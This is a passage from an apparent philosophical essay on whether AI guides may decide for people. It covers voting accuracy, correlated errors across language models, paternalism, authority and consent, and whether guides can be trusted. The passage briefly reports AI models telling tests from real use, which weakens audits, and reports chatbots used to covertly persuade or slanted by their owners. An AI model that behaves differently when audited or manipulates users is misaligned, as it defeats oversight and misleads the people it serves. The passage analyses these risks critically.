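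The gaps in the record mean an AI's published accuracy may overstate how well it would serve the people it guides. They don't show that human judgement is better, because people learn from incomplete records too. A judge also learns from arrests and never sees what the people she jailed would have done if released.

### Ranking options requires values

Now suppose the AI's forecasts are perfect, and it tells the voter that the fuel tax would prevent 20 deaths a year from air pollution and cost 100,000 rural households £150 a year each. The households would pay £15 million a year in total, or £750,000 for each death prevented. Someone who thinks society should pay up to £1 million to prevent a death has a reason to support the tax, and someone who would stop at £500,000 has a reason to oppose it, even if they agree on every fact. The AI cannot recommend a vote until someone tells it how much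 society should pay to prevent a death. It would also need a value judgment about whether it matters that the people who pay live far from the people who breathe the cleaner air.

If the voter doesn't supply these values, the system's developers will, perhaps without noticing. Susienka's example is an image generator that Google released in 2024 with hidden instructions to show a diverse range of people. When asked for German soldiers in 1943 uniforms, it produced a racially mixed group. The public noticed because the pictures were absurd. People would be less likely to notice a hidden assumption that rural incomes matter slightly less than urban health, because the resulting recommendation would look reasonable.

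Asking the voter for her values works only if she has settled ones. The fuel tax may be one of the hard choices Kozlovski discusses, in which the options are what Ruth Chang calls "on a par". The voter could then know all the facts and still be undecided, even after the government improved the plan by adding an evening bus.

A defender of AI guidance can reply that the tax is either better or worse and the voter hasn't worked out which. If so, a sufficiently clever AI might work it out for her. The philosopher John Broome thinks that in many such cases it is vague which option is better, as it can be vague whether a man is bald. On his view, as on Chang's, there is no answer for an AI to find.

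Probably all three descriptions fit some decisions. Someone torn between two pension funds may be missing a fact about fees. Kozlovski's example of a hard choice for a whole society is whether to protect the worst-off or help those who would benefit most, and a person torn between those options may already have every fact. He accepts that programmers could easily write software to pick an option in such cases. But in his comparison, a person facing a hard choice is like an author rather than a detective, so a machine good at finding answers has no advantage. If neither option is better, an AI cannot choose the better one, and premise 4 is false for that choice however capable the AI becomes.

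### A vote among 101 people

When a question has a right answer, a group can be much more accurate than its members. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in the 18th century that if voters choose between two options, judge independently and are each right more than half the time, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. If each of 101 people is right with probability p, the probability that the majority is right is the sum of C(101, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ for k from 51 to 101, where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from 101.

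With p at 60%, about 61 people will be right on average, and the number rarely falls as low as 50. The table compares this with two other cases: people follow an AI adviser that is right 90% of the time, or manipulation makes each of them less accurate.

| How the 101 people decide | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| Each judges independently and is right 60% of the time | 98% |
| Everyone follows the adviser | 90% |
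| 20 follow the adviser and 81 judge independently at 60% | 93% |
| Each judges independently, but manipulation has cut accuracy to 45% | 16% |

Defenders of AI guidance can point to the last row. When people are wrong more often than right, a majority vote is far less accurate than any one of them. Following the adviser would raise the majority's accuracy from 16% to 90%, so the case for guidance is very strong in these conditions.

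Their opponents can point out that the same public beats the adviser when it isn't manipulated. Restoring each person's accuracy to just 57% would be enough. If people's judgement can be protected, protecting it would therefore be better than replacing it.

When the independent majority is wrong, 48 or 49 people are typically still right and can argue for another vote, but when all 101 people follow a wrong adviser, nobody is left to object. The table also shows that the benefit of independence is lost even if only 34 people follow the adviser. The majority is then right only about 90% of the time, because a bloc that large nearly always decides the result.

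With a pension, unlike an election, each person mostly lives with her own choice rather than the majority's. Someone who is right 60% of the time gains a lot by following an adviser who is right 90% of the time. But if everyone follows the same adviser, a single mistake could leave them all poor in retirement.

But 98% is too optimistic, because real voters read the same newspapers and talk to each other, so their judgments aren't independent. At the extreme, if 100 people copied one neighbour who was right 60% of the time, the majority would be right only 60% of the time. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) notes that correlated errors can reduce the majority's advantage or even reverse it.

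The 16% figure also depends on people making errors independently. Suppose a manipulator deceives everybody on one question in four and leaves them alone on the others. Each person is still right 45% of the time overall, but the majority is right on about 73% of questions. Manipulation lowers the majority's accuracy to 16% only if it pushes individual accuracy below 50% on nearly every question while leaving people's errors independent.

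It is also unclear whether manipulation would lower people's accuracy by 15 points. Kalla's covert chatbot shifted answers to a yes-or-no policy question by about 1 percentage point in eight weeks. If that shift were entirely towards the wrong answer, individual accuracy would fall from 60% to 59%, and the majority would still be right about 97% of the time. His single open conversation had an effect of 21 points, and a shift of that size towards the wrong answer would leave the majority right only about 1% of the time. But that would require everyone to have the conversation, and only with one side's chatbot.

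### Whether different models make different mistakes

People could avoid the weakness of following one adviser by following many whose mistakes were unrelated. With 101 independent advisers, each right 90% of the time, the majority would almost never be wrong. Several companies sell capable AI models, but the evidence suggests that the models' mistakes overlap far too much for this to work.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so they would have matched a third of the time by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies.

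Newer models have the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two AI-written answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time on the main test, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors.

Under a standard formula, n judges with an average error correlation of ρ provide about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 therefore provide about as much as 1.4 independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because the total can never exceed 1/0.56, or about 1.8. The formula doesn't predict how often a majority vote is right, so the votes were measured separately. The three models' majority was right 93.3% of the time on the main test,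 little better than a single model. On a second test, about the safety of answers, the majority was right 68% of the time, while the models separately averaged 71%.

The pattern is similar when AI answers questions that a person might ask. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions about that country's legal system. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a user who didn't know the law couldn't have told which one.

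Sometimes no model has the right answer. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Josef Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 developers, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. Choosing among the models' answers could not have solved those problems. Based on how often pairs of models failed together, Chen had expected about 2%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%.

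Studies like these may overstate how much models' errors overlap. If a test's answer key is wrong, every good model will be marked wrong for the same correct answer. This distorts results most for the best models, because they make few real errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists flawed questions and biases learned from similar training text as possible explanations for shared errors. Hard questions could also cause models to fail together, though Hossain and colleagues found that adjusting for difficulty barely changed the result on their main test.

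Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models to forecast 568 events and found an average error correlation of 0.77. He compares this with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, taken from other research. But when something unlikely happens, all sensible forecasters err in the same direction, which raises the correlation even if none of them copied another. The comparison would be more convincing if he had measured human errors on the same questions.

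Shared mistakes are hard for users to detect. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that a panel looks the same whether its advisers are all wrong or all right. Three independent advisers, each right 90% of the time, would all be wrong on only one question in a thousand, so their agreement would be excellent evidence. Agreement among three chatbots that learned from similar text is much weaker evidence. A voter who checks one chatbot's claim about fuel taxes with two others may become far more confident without having learned much.

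The voter might do better to ask someone who reasons differently, even if that person is less accurate. Hossain and colleagues found that adding five weaker models to six leading ones made the group equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9, because the weaker models made different mistakes. Majority accuracy rose from 90% to 91.5%. A neighbour who drives to work could help the voter in the same way, unless he has just asked the same chatbot about the tax.

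## May people be guided for their own good?

An AI system might judge better than the voter which pension fund suits her, but that doesn't settle whether it may choose the fund for her. A surgeon usually knows more than her patient about which operation would help him, yet she needs his consent to operate.

Advice that the voter asks for doesn't interfere with anyone. Paternalism means interfering with someone's choice, without their consent, for their own good. It begins when an employer, a company or a government uses the system to block her choice or to choose for her. The pension is a simpler test than the ballot because she is the one who will live on it. Her vote helps decide how much tax millions of other people pay, so the question of who should control it can't depend only on her own good.

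### Mill's two arguments

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill made the classic case against paternalism. He held that society may use force against an adult to prevent harm to others, but never merely for the adult's own good. Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, points out that these are two separate principles and that hardly anyone disputes the first. The second still permits advice and encouragement, even when the person hasn't asked for it. Mill required only that the person make the final decision, so he would allow pension software to nag the voter every week.

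One of his arguments is that the most ordinary man or woman knows far more about their own feelings and circumstances than anybody else can. Officials who overrule people have to rely on general presumptions, which may be false and, even if true, may not fit the particular case.

AI weakens this argument. An assistant with ten years of the voter's bank statements and messages would not need general presumptions about people like her. It might see that she spends more whenever she works nights, which she has never noticed. It would know less about how much she dreads another decade in her job, unless she had told it. Mill also said that each person has the strongest interest in her own well-being, and knowing more about her doesn't give a guide that interest. The company that owns the assistant mainly wants to make money from it, and could use the same knowledge to sell her a worse pension.

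Mill's other argument is that choosing develops a person. People improve their judgement and self-control by using them, as they do their muscles. Someone who lets the world choose his plan of life needs only the "ape-like" faculty of imitation. Mill admitted that such a person might be guided along a good path and kept out of harm's way, but asked what he would be worth as a human being. He imagined machines in human form that could build houses, fight battles, try court cases and say prayers, and thought it would be a considerable loss to exchange even the imperfect people of his day for them.

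Mill's argument holds even if an AI knows the voter better than she knows herself, because it doesn't depend on her choosing well. It is a strong objection to letting the AI decide how she should live, but a weak one to letting it do her arithmetic. Comparing the fees of 400 funds exercises few of the powers Mill cared about, and software that does it in a second may leave her a free evening to think about changing careers. Mill also thought it absurd for people to live as if nobody had learned anything before they were born.

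### Conly's case for coercion

The American philosopher Sarah Conly thinks that respecting people's choices often means leaving them to suffer. In *Against Autonomy*, she argues that people are bad at choosing the means to their own ends, and that education and willpower do too little to help. When she wrote, about a fifth of American adults still smoked, and she thought most of them probably wished they didn't. She would ban cigarettes and trans fats, make restaurants serve smaller portions, raise compulsory savings and limit how much people may borrow.

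Conly's central example is a man about to drink antifreeze because he thinks it is a sports drink. If he didn't believe her warning, she would grab his arm, and almost everyone would agree that she should. She thinks many ordinary situations are essentially the same, because people seriously harm themselves only because of an error in thinking. In her view, the only test for interfering is whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, including the psychological burden on the people affected. A review, *Against autonomy* (2014), calls this means-only paternalism, because the government would help people reach their own goals without telling them what their goals should be.

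AI could strengthen her case. A ban treats everyone alike, but a system like Sunstein's choice engines could, in principle, stop a smoker who wants to live to 90 and leave alone one who has decided the pleasure is worth the risk.

However, one of Conly's safeguards would not carry over to AI. She says coercive laws need not lead to rule by an elite, because everybody shares the same weaknesses in reasoning and so no group has a claim to power over the rest. The argument for AI guidance is that AI does not share those weaknesses.

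In his review of *Against Autonomy*, Gerald Dworkin first objects to punishing people for endangering themselves. A court can tell a reckless driver that he endangered other people, but it would have to tell a motorcyclist without a helmet that it was punishing him for endangering himself. Dworkin thinks that imprudence does not deserve the condemnation that comes with punishment, though he accepts that the state could tax risky behaviour or require cars that won't start until the driver has fastened the seat belt. Pension software that refuses to make a transfer punishes nobody, just like the seat belt device, so this objection has little force against AI guidance.

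Dworkin's next objection, a more serious one, is that people don't all put their health first. Some cancer patients refuse chemotherapy to preserve their fertility, and Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions that would save their lives. Competent patients have the right to refuse treatment even though some will choose against their own health, and Dworkin doubts that a cost-benefit test alone can justify this right. Conly could answer that she means to serve whatever aims people have. But somebody then has to find out what those aims are, and much of the evidence is what people choose when nobody stops them.

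Dworkin also questions her suggestion that a government might promote liberty overall by restricting it in particular cases. In almost all her examples, the gain is in health or length of life, not liberty. He adds that promoting a value isn't the only way to respect it. Someone who takes promises seriously, for example, won't break one to get two other people to keep theirs. He compares opponents of paternalism to defenders of democracy, who think badly informed people should still have the vote.

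Everyone agrees that the man shouldn't drink anti-freeze, including the man himself once he knows what it is. People disagree about which option in an election is harmful, so the anti-freeze example doesn't support the company's offer to fill in the voter's ballot.

### Nudges

Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler proposed a milder remedy for the same weaknesses. A school canteen can put the healthy food at eye level, and an employer can enrol its staff in a pension unless they opt out. People keep all their options, so Sunstein and Thaler call their view libertarian paternalism.

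Supporters' best argument for guiding people for their own good is that some framing is unavoidable. A canteen, for example, has to put some food at eye level. Since any arrangement will influence some people, they argue, the canteen may as well choose one that does them good.

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch replied in a 2010 article, *To Nudge or Not to Nudge*. They accepted that circumstances always shape people's choices, but thought it mattered whether someone shaped them on purpose. In their view, a person who deliberately exploits flaws in someone's thinking substitutes his judgement for hers and reduces her control over her deliberation, even if he means well. Giving her information or arguments doesn't do this, because she can assess them.

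Sunstein and Thaler are right that an employer can't avoid having a default fund. Choosing a bad fund or a random one would not show the voter more respect than choosing a good one. But the need for a default doesn't excuse every other way of steering her. Nothing forces the employer to hide the opt-out button, or to use an AI system that prompts her to decide at 11 p.m. because it has learned that she gives in when she is tired. Hausman and Welch's objection applies fully to that system, but much less to a default fund if the employer tells her how it chose the fund and how to leave it.

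Conly attacks nudges from the opposite side. She says that insofar as they are manipulative, they fail to respect people's capacity for rational choice, and that they also get poor results because people can still smoke or save nothing, a combination she calls "the worst of both worlds". Sunstein reviewed her book, and First Things' *Justifying Paternalism* quotes his remark that she wants "to go far beyond nudges". Her complaint is fair when a nudge works by stealth, but an open default is different because people who ignore it often have a reason to, such as an employee who is paying off an expensive debt before she starts to save.

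### Choices that are not voluntary

People who reject Conly's view may still have to accept some guidance. The strongest argument for letting AI overrule people starts from soft paternalism, the view that interference is justified only when a choice is not voluntary. Its best-known defender was the American philosopher Joel Feinberg. The argument goes like this:

1. Other people may stop someone from harming herself if her choice isn't voluntary enough.
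2. A choice that rests on deception is not fully voluntary.
3. Manipulators deceive people into choices that harm them.
4. Therefore other people may interfere with those choices, and may use an AI guide to do it.

In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, Feinberg directly supports the second step. A choice is fully voluntary when the person knows all the relevant facts and is free from coercion and compulsion. Misinformation, drink, excitement and neurosis all make a choice less voluntary, so voluntariness is a matter of degree. A man who sprinkles arsenic on his eggs because he thinks it is salt hasn't chosen to eat arsenic. In Feinberg's view, a choice that isn't voluntary is as alien to the person as someone else's choice.

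If a chatbot persuades the voter to move her savings into a new fund by lying about its fees, she has not chosen to pay those fees. Software that stopped the transfer would protect her from the manipulator's choice rather than her own. Someone who cares a great deal about liberty could accept this, and Mill probably would have.

But Mill's own example shows how little this permits. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, an official may seize him and turn him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If harm is possible but not certain, the official should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious or too agitated to think. The man's ignorance justifies a temporary restriction, as The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* notes, but it doesn't give anyone the right to direct what he does afterward.

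Feinberg adds that a policeman who sees a man about to chop off his own hand may stop him by force, since hardly anyone would do that voluntarily. The man must then have a chance to show a tribunal that he is calm and competent and still wants to go ahead. The tribunal should judge only whether the choice "really is his", not whether it is wise.

Soft paternalism therefore favours restoring the voter's ability to choose over choosing for her. The right way to do that depends on what went wrong:

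| What made her choice less voluntary | How to restore it | When someone else might have to choose |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot lied about the fund's fees | Tell her the true fees | A deadline passes before anyone can reach her |
| A caller told her to decide tonight | Delay the transfer for a week | Delay would itself cost her most of her savings |
| She has a high fever | Wait until she recovers | The decision can't wait |

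In the experiments on resistance, disclosing a chatbot's instructions halved its effect, and promptly correcting an AI's lies reversed their effect. These results suggest that restoration often works. As long as such remedies are available, soft paternalism does not justify taking over the decision.

Defenders of AI guidance can reply that correction sometimes fails, as it does in one of Feinberg's own examples. Richard Roe asks his doctor for a drug, and the doctor says it will harm him. If Roe insists that it won't, the state backs the doctor and keeps the drug from him, because he is wrong about a medical fact and so is not choosing the harm. A voter who still believes the chatbot after seeing the true fees is in much the same position, so there may be a good case for letting the software block the transfer.

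If Roe instead accepts the facts and says that the pleasure is worth the harm, Feinberg thinks the state can hardly declare his philosophy of life unsound, unless the risk is so extreme that no sane person seems likely to accept it. This second Roe resembles the voter who knows that a fund is risky and wants it anyway, and the voter who knows what the fuel tax will cost her and supports it. A guide that overruled either voter would be judging her values.

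Even in the first case, the doctor only withholds a drug and doesn't give Roe a different one against his will. Blocking a transfer leaves the voter's savings where she last chose to put them, whereas moving them to the fund an AI prefers needs further justification. Sometimes there is no neutral option, for instance if the voter is delirious in hospital and her pension form is due at midnight. The guide should then pick an option that she can easily reverse and that fits what she wanted before she fell ill.

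The argument also needs evidence about particular people. Persuasion experiments mostly report averages, and we can't tell from an average whose minds a chatbot changed. If a covert chatbot like Kalla's changed one person's answer in a hundred, a guide that overruled all hundred people would overrule 99 whose answers the chatbot hadn't changed.

Stopping the manipulator avoids this problem, because nobody has to work out which choices were voluntary. Mill faced a similar question when he asked whether the law should allow people to run gambling houses, given that it must allow people to gamble. He saw considerable force in the argument that the state may exclude the influence of people who profit from what they recommend, so that others can choose, "wisely or foolishly, on their own prompting". He wouldn't say whether this justified punishing the owners while their customers went free. But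 he thought alcohol sellers' interest in promoting drunkenness was a real evil that justified restrictions on them. By the same reasoning, a government that worries about a company's chatbots should regulate the company before it overrules the people who talk to them.

### Where to draw the line

Conly objects that there is no line between voluntary and involuntary choices. Some motorcyclists know the statistics on head injuries but have never vividly imagined such an injury. She sees no neutral way to decide whether they are informed, and she thinks most people are half-informed in this way most of the time. If manipulated choices are involuntary because people don't fully grasp what they are doing, then a great many ordinary choices are involuntary too.

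In his later work, Feinberg asked only that a choice be voluntary *enough*, with a higher standard when the harm is greater or harder to reverse. Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, doubts that even this weaker requirement can settle when paternalism is justified. He considers a law requiring people to wear bright red in the woods during hunting season. He supposes that everyone who breaks it fully understands the danger and has insurance, and that the hunters feel no guilt about accidents. He still thinks the law is sensible, because it saves the lives of reckless people while restricting their freedom very little.

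Feinberg could not accept this reason for the law. *Feinberg's Anti-Paternalism and the Balancing Strategy* (2005) quotes his view that sovereignty over one's own life is "an all or nothing concept", so preventing a large harm does not justify even a small interference. Arneson calls such absolutism fanaticism. Arneson is probably right about the red jacket, which few hikers would mind wearing if it saved lives.

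If Arneson is right, the state may sometimes stop people from ruining themselves even when nobody has manipulated them. Pension software might block the voter from putting all her savings into one company, however well she understood the risk. But this doesn't support the broader case for handing decisions to AI. Arneson defends occasional coercion to prevent disaster, and he says that a life in which other people give the orders would not be a good one.

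### Better judgement and the right to decide

So far the guide has only stopped people from doing things. A guide that tells people what to do claims authority over them, and the most influential account of when such a claim is justified comes from Joseph Raz, whose theory of autonomy appeared earlier. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is that authority exists to serve the people under it. *The Service Conception*, a paper on his theory, sets out two of his conditions:

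- Under the **normal justification thesis**, a person must act better on the reasons that already apply to her if she tries to follow the authority than if she doesn't.
- Under the **independence condition**, the matter must be one where it is better to act on those reasons than to decide for oneself.

Suppose an AI adviser correctly identifies the cheaper of two similar funds 90% of the time, and the voter does so 60% of the time. She already has a reason to avoid needless fees, and she will act on it better by always following the adviser than by overruling it whenever she disagrees. The adviser therefore meets the first condition. It probably meets the second too, since few people think working out fees for oneself has special value.

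On this account, an adviser's authority can vary by person and by subject. The adviser may have authority over the voter about fees but none over her sister, who is an actuary and gets the answer right 95% of the time. It would lose its authority over the voter if its owner started slanting the results, because following it would then serve the owner's reasons and not hers. If premise 2 is true, she may be unable to tell whether the adviser meets the first condition.

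The independence condition excludes much of what the company offers. People generally think it better to choose their own husband or career, even if somebody else would choose better. The condition also excludes guidance on the hard choices Kozlovski described, where a person settles what kind of life to live by committing herself to one. It probably excludes guidance on voting too, since a vote is meant to register what the citizen thinks. If software decides how everyone votes, an election can no longer show whether people consent to their government.

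David Estlund, whose objection to rule by experts Danaher adapted, argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that expertise doesn't by itself give anyone the right to rule. In his view, political power needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept, and people can reasonably disagree about who the experts are. For example, they may suspect that a highly qualified group has biases nobody has found yet. It is at least as reasonable to suspect this of a language model, whose developers can't fully explain its answers.

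*Legitimacy, Democracy and Razian Authority* makes a related criticism, that the normal justification thesis fails to capture what makes a democratic government legitimate. Suppose an AI set better fuel taxes than parliament does, so that most citizens would act better on their own reasons by obeying it. Many people would still think it had no right to set them, because nobody had voted for it or could vote it out. A follower of Raz could reply that people should decide taxation for themselves, but no individual decides tax policy for herself under any system. Under the AI, each citizen would lose an equal say, which is better understood as a relationship among citizens than as a benefit to each of them separately.

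None of this counts against an adviser that people consult and can ignore. Such an adviser isn't anyone's boss, so Estlund's objection applies only once the advice starts to bind people.

### Deference and understanding

Even when people are free to ignore advice, they lose something if they defer to it without judging the reasons. The philosopher Alison Hills argued in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that people who defer on moral questions give up moral understanding, even if the adviser is reliable and they come to know the right answer.

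Hills defines understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can explain why in her own words, and can work out what to think when the circumstances change. Suppose a reliable AI tells the voter that the fuel tax is unfair to people in villages without a bus, and she accepts this on its word. She may now know that the tax is unfair. But she can't explain why to her neighbour, and when the government proposes a tax on heating oil instead, she has to ask the AI again.

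Hills also thinks understanding matters for acting well, because a good person does the right thing for the reasons that make it right. Similarly, Mill wrote that adopting any opinion without finding its grounds convincing is likely to weaken a person's reason.

The obvious reply is that getting the answer right sometimes matters more than understanding it. A man who can't see why his jokes upset a colleague should stop telling them as soon as someone he trusts says they do, and try to understand why afterwards. Likewise, a voter with an hour left before the polls close should rely on someone she trusts if she would otherwise vote on a rumour. People also lose much less by deferring to others on plain facts than on values, since few need to understand how an actuary calculates life expectancy.

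Hills's argument allows moral advice from AI, because she distinguishes deferring to advice from using it. The voter can ask for the reasons, test them against cases she knows about and then make up her own mind. A chatbot could be very useful for this, perhaps more so than a busy priest or professor. But her argument counts heavily against an assistant that gives only a verdict, and even more against one that sends off the ballot.

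### Consent to delegation

If the voter freely asks software to manage her pension, much of the argument over paternalism no longer applies. In *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy*, Formosa (2021) says that paternalism disrespects people's autonomy by bypassing their consent, and choosing to delegate doesn't bypass it. He also argues that handing a decision to a machine need not reduce a person's autonomy, since the help may let her achieve things that matter more to her.

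Formosa describes three arrangements that involve different amounts of consent. In an opt-in system, the software suggests funds and waits for the voter to pick one. In an opt-out system, it moves her money unless she objects. In a "no way out" system, it acts and she has no say. Silence in an opt-out system is weak evidence of consent, because she may have missed the message. A company that wants to rely on her consent should therefore ask her at least once.

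People sometimes want to give up the power to change their minds. Suppose the voter knows that she panics when share prices fall, so she tells her assistant to ignore any order to sell for the first 30 days. The market drops, she demands to sell, and the assistant refuses. According to Arneson, Feinberg's theory supports the refusal, because a person's earlier voluntary choice may bind her later self. The theory also has a harsher implication, which is that if a young adult voluntarily takes up smoking, knowing that older smokers tend to regret it, his older self has no claim against that choice.

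Mill set a limit on self-binding. He thought the law was right not to enforce a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery, because we respect a person's choices for the sake of his liberty, and by selling himself he gives up all future use of it. Mill added that people should perhaps have some freedom to withdraw from any contract that isn't about money. On his view, the voter may tie up her savings for 30 days, or even until she is 65, but she may not sign an irrevocable contract that lets an AI decide where she lives, whom she marries and what work she does, however happy she is with it today.

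A right to withdraw is also worth little unless people can use it. To leave her assistant, the voter would need to have a copy of her records, find another adviser or know enough to manage alone, and be able to afford the fee for leaving. Long use may make all of these conditions harder to meet.

Consent to delegate a vote is different, because a vote is a share of power over other people. Mill said that a person should be free to do as he likes in his own concerns but not when he acts for somebody else, and that the state must watch over any power it gives one person over another. A voter who lets a company's software fill in her ballot gives that company a little power over her fellow citizens, who have not agreed to it.

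A manipulated person may also be unable to consent to a guide. Premises 2 and 3 of the argument for AI guidance are that people can't resist AI's influence and that their choices are no longer their own. If so, the voter's decision to hire the guide isn't her own either, and her signature gives the company no permission. If her signature does count, she can still make at least one important decision for herself, and the company has to explain why she can't make others. The company is also trying to influence her when it advertises that she is helpless without its product.

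The company can escape this dilemma if manipulation is only partial. A campaign's chatbot may have deceived her about the fuel tax without affecting her judgement of pension software. Feinberg's sliding standard then gives a sensible answer. Her consent is probably voluntary enough for a pension assistant she can stop using next month, because a mistake would cost her little. Her consent would need to be much more clearly voluntary for her to hand over her life savings for 20 years.

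For agreements of that size, the law could require some proof that the choice was hers. Mill approved of requiring signatures and witnesses for contracts, so that people could later show that a contract was genuine and valid. Before a long delegation to an AI, the law could likewise require a waiting period and a conversation with an independent adviser whom the company doesn't pay.

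## Could a trusted guide manipulate people or weaken their judgement?

A waiting period and an independent adviser would protect the voter only if she could tell, by the end of the wait, whether the assistant deserved her trust. If premise 2 is right about how helpless people are against manipulation, it is hard to see how they could get a trustworthy guide and keep it trustworthy, as premise 5 requires. Someone who can't tell an honest chatbot from a dishonest one when discussing fuel tax will have the same trouble when choosing a guide.

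### The selection problem

To benefit from a guide, the voter has to choose a good one, check that it is still working for her, and dismiss it if it isn't. The selection problem is that all of this takes the kind of judgement the guide was meant to replace. A dishonest company could even sell her its assistant using the same methods the campaign used to win her support for the tax.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman examined a similar problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). A layperson who hears two experts disagree usually can't assess their evidence directly. Goldman pointed out that she can still consider how well each answers the other, what other experts think of them, their qualifications, what they stand to gain, and how often they have been right before. He thought the past record might be her best evidence, because people can often check a prediction they couldn't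 have made themselves. For example, someone who knows no astronomy can see whether an eclipse happens on the day an astronomer predicted.

The voter might choose her guide early, while her judgement is still good, much as people appoint someone to manage their affairs before dementia sets in. But a company can replace the model behind an assistant, so after a few years she might be taking advice from a system that shares only its name with the one she chose. She could insist on keeping the original version, but it would soon be out of date. Choosing early also assumes that people are competent now, and if they are, manipulation is not yet a reason to hand over their decisions.

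Expert auditors could check guides on everyone's behalf. The voter would then have to trust the auditors, but this is a smaller problem because one public inspection can serve millions of people and rival experts can criticise it. The reliability of an audit depends heavily on who pays for it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. AI is also difficult to audit because, as Bengio and colleagues report, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. An auditor who asks a guide 10,000 questions may therefore learn only how it behaves during an audit.

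Competition between guides helps fix faults that customers can see. If an assistant keeps losing the voter's documents, she will switch to another, and the first assistant's maker will fix the fault or lose money. But if she can't see a slant, no company will win her business by removing it. Comparing several assistants may not reveal the slant either, since different companies' models often make the same mistakes. She would learn more from guides whose owners want opposite things, because the campaign against the fuel tax has a strong reason to look for whatever the other side's chatbot left out.

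The most promising solution is a guide whose work is easier to check than the claims it screens. For example, the guide could show a voter each claim that a campaign's chatbot made about fuel tax next to the sentence in the official statistics that supports or contradicts it. She could then open a few of those sources herself.

The chance of catching a guide's errors by checking a few sources depends on how common the errors are. If the guide misreports 1% of its sources at random and a user checks 50, she has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of catching at least one error. With 300 checks, the chance is 95%. Few people would check 300 sources, but 300 users who each checked one and shared the results would have the same chance. The calculation fails if the guide misreports sources only to people who never check, or if it quotes every source correctly but leaves out the ones that matter. Checking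 sources also doesn't help with advice about values, because there is no source to check.

If people were as helpless as described in premise 2, none of these escapes would work, since somebody has to read the audit or open the source. The experiments on resistance suggest that people are only partly helpless, especially when they have others to rely on. If so, they can probably find a decent guide for many purposes, but they also have less need to let it decide for them.

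### Owners who can change the guide

A guide that is honest when the voter chooses it may not stay honest if its owner has a reason to change it, such as advertising. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for adults in the United States who used the free version or the cheapest subscription. The company promised that advertisements would be labelled, appear separately from ChatGPT's answers and not influence them. It also said it would keep advertisements away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics. OpenAI would use the topic of a conversation to choose which advertisement to show, but it promised that advertisers would not see the conversation itself.

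None of this shows that an advertiser has ever changed an answer. A labelled advertisement is far more open than the campaign's secret instructions, and the income helps pay for access for people who can't afford a subscription. But a company that earns money when its users buy things has a reason to prefer the answer that leads to a sale. A user who asks about pensions can't see whether the company is keeping its promise, and the company could revise that promise after she has spent five years telling the assistant about her finances.

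Owners can have political reasons too. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that somebody had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation. Users noticed because the replies were so out of place, but they would probably have missed a change that made answers about fuel tax slightly more favourable. In China, regulations in force since 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so the state openly limits what a guide may tell people.

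The people a guide's faults would hurt most can rarely correct them. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 AI experts in three rounds, letting them see and respond to each other's reasoning. The experts judged users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI risks, but gave developers, governments and regulators most of the responsibility for dealing with them. This is only expert opinion, and it covers risks from cyberattacks to unemployment. But it fits the voter's position well, since she would be harmed by a slanted pension adviser that only its owner could correct.

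The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people who depend on the owner are less free even if it never misuses its power. In *Republicanism* (1997), he says that one person dominates another by being able to interfere in her choices without having to take account of her interests or opinions. He counts manipulation as a form of interference. In a later book he illustrates the idea with Nora, the heroine of Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband Torvald dotes on her and lets her do nearly everything she wants. In Pettit's view she isn't free, because she can do these things only as long as Torvald lets her.

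By this reasoning, a company dominates the voter if it can redirect her assistant whenever it likes, even if the advice has always been excellent. She is in the same position as the woman who needed her husband's permission to vote.

Some philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is, so Nora's options are open if there is practically no chance that Torvald will stop her. One answer in Pettit's spirit is that it is implausible that Nora could become freer by flattering Torvald until he was sure to say yes, as this view implies.

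The dispute matters less for AI guides than it might seem. Over twenty years, a company may change managers, run short of money or come under pressure from a new government, so the chance of interference is rarely negligible. Both sides can also agree on what would help, because Pettit objects to power that the people under it don't control, not to every kind of dependence. The voter is much less like Nora if she can move her records to another assistant in an afternoon and can sue the first company for misleading her. But if her assistant holds the only record of her finances and her employer accepts no other assistant, her position is a lot like Nora's, even if the company is kind.

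### Guides trained to please

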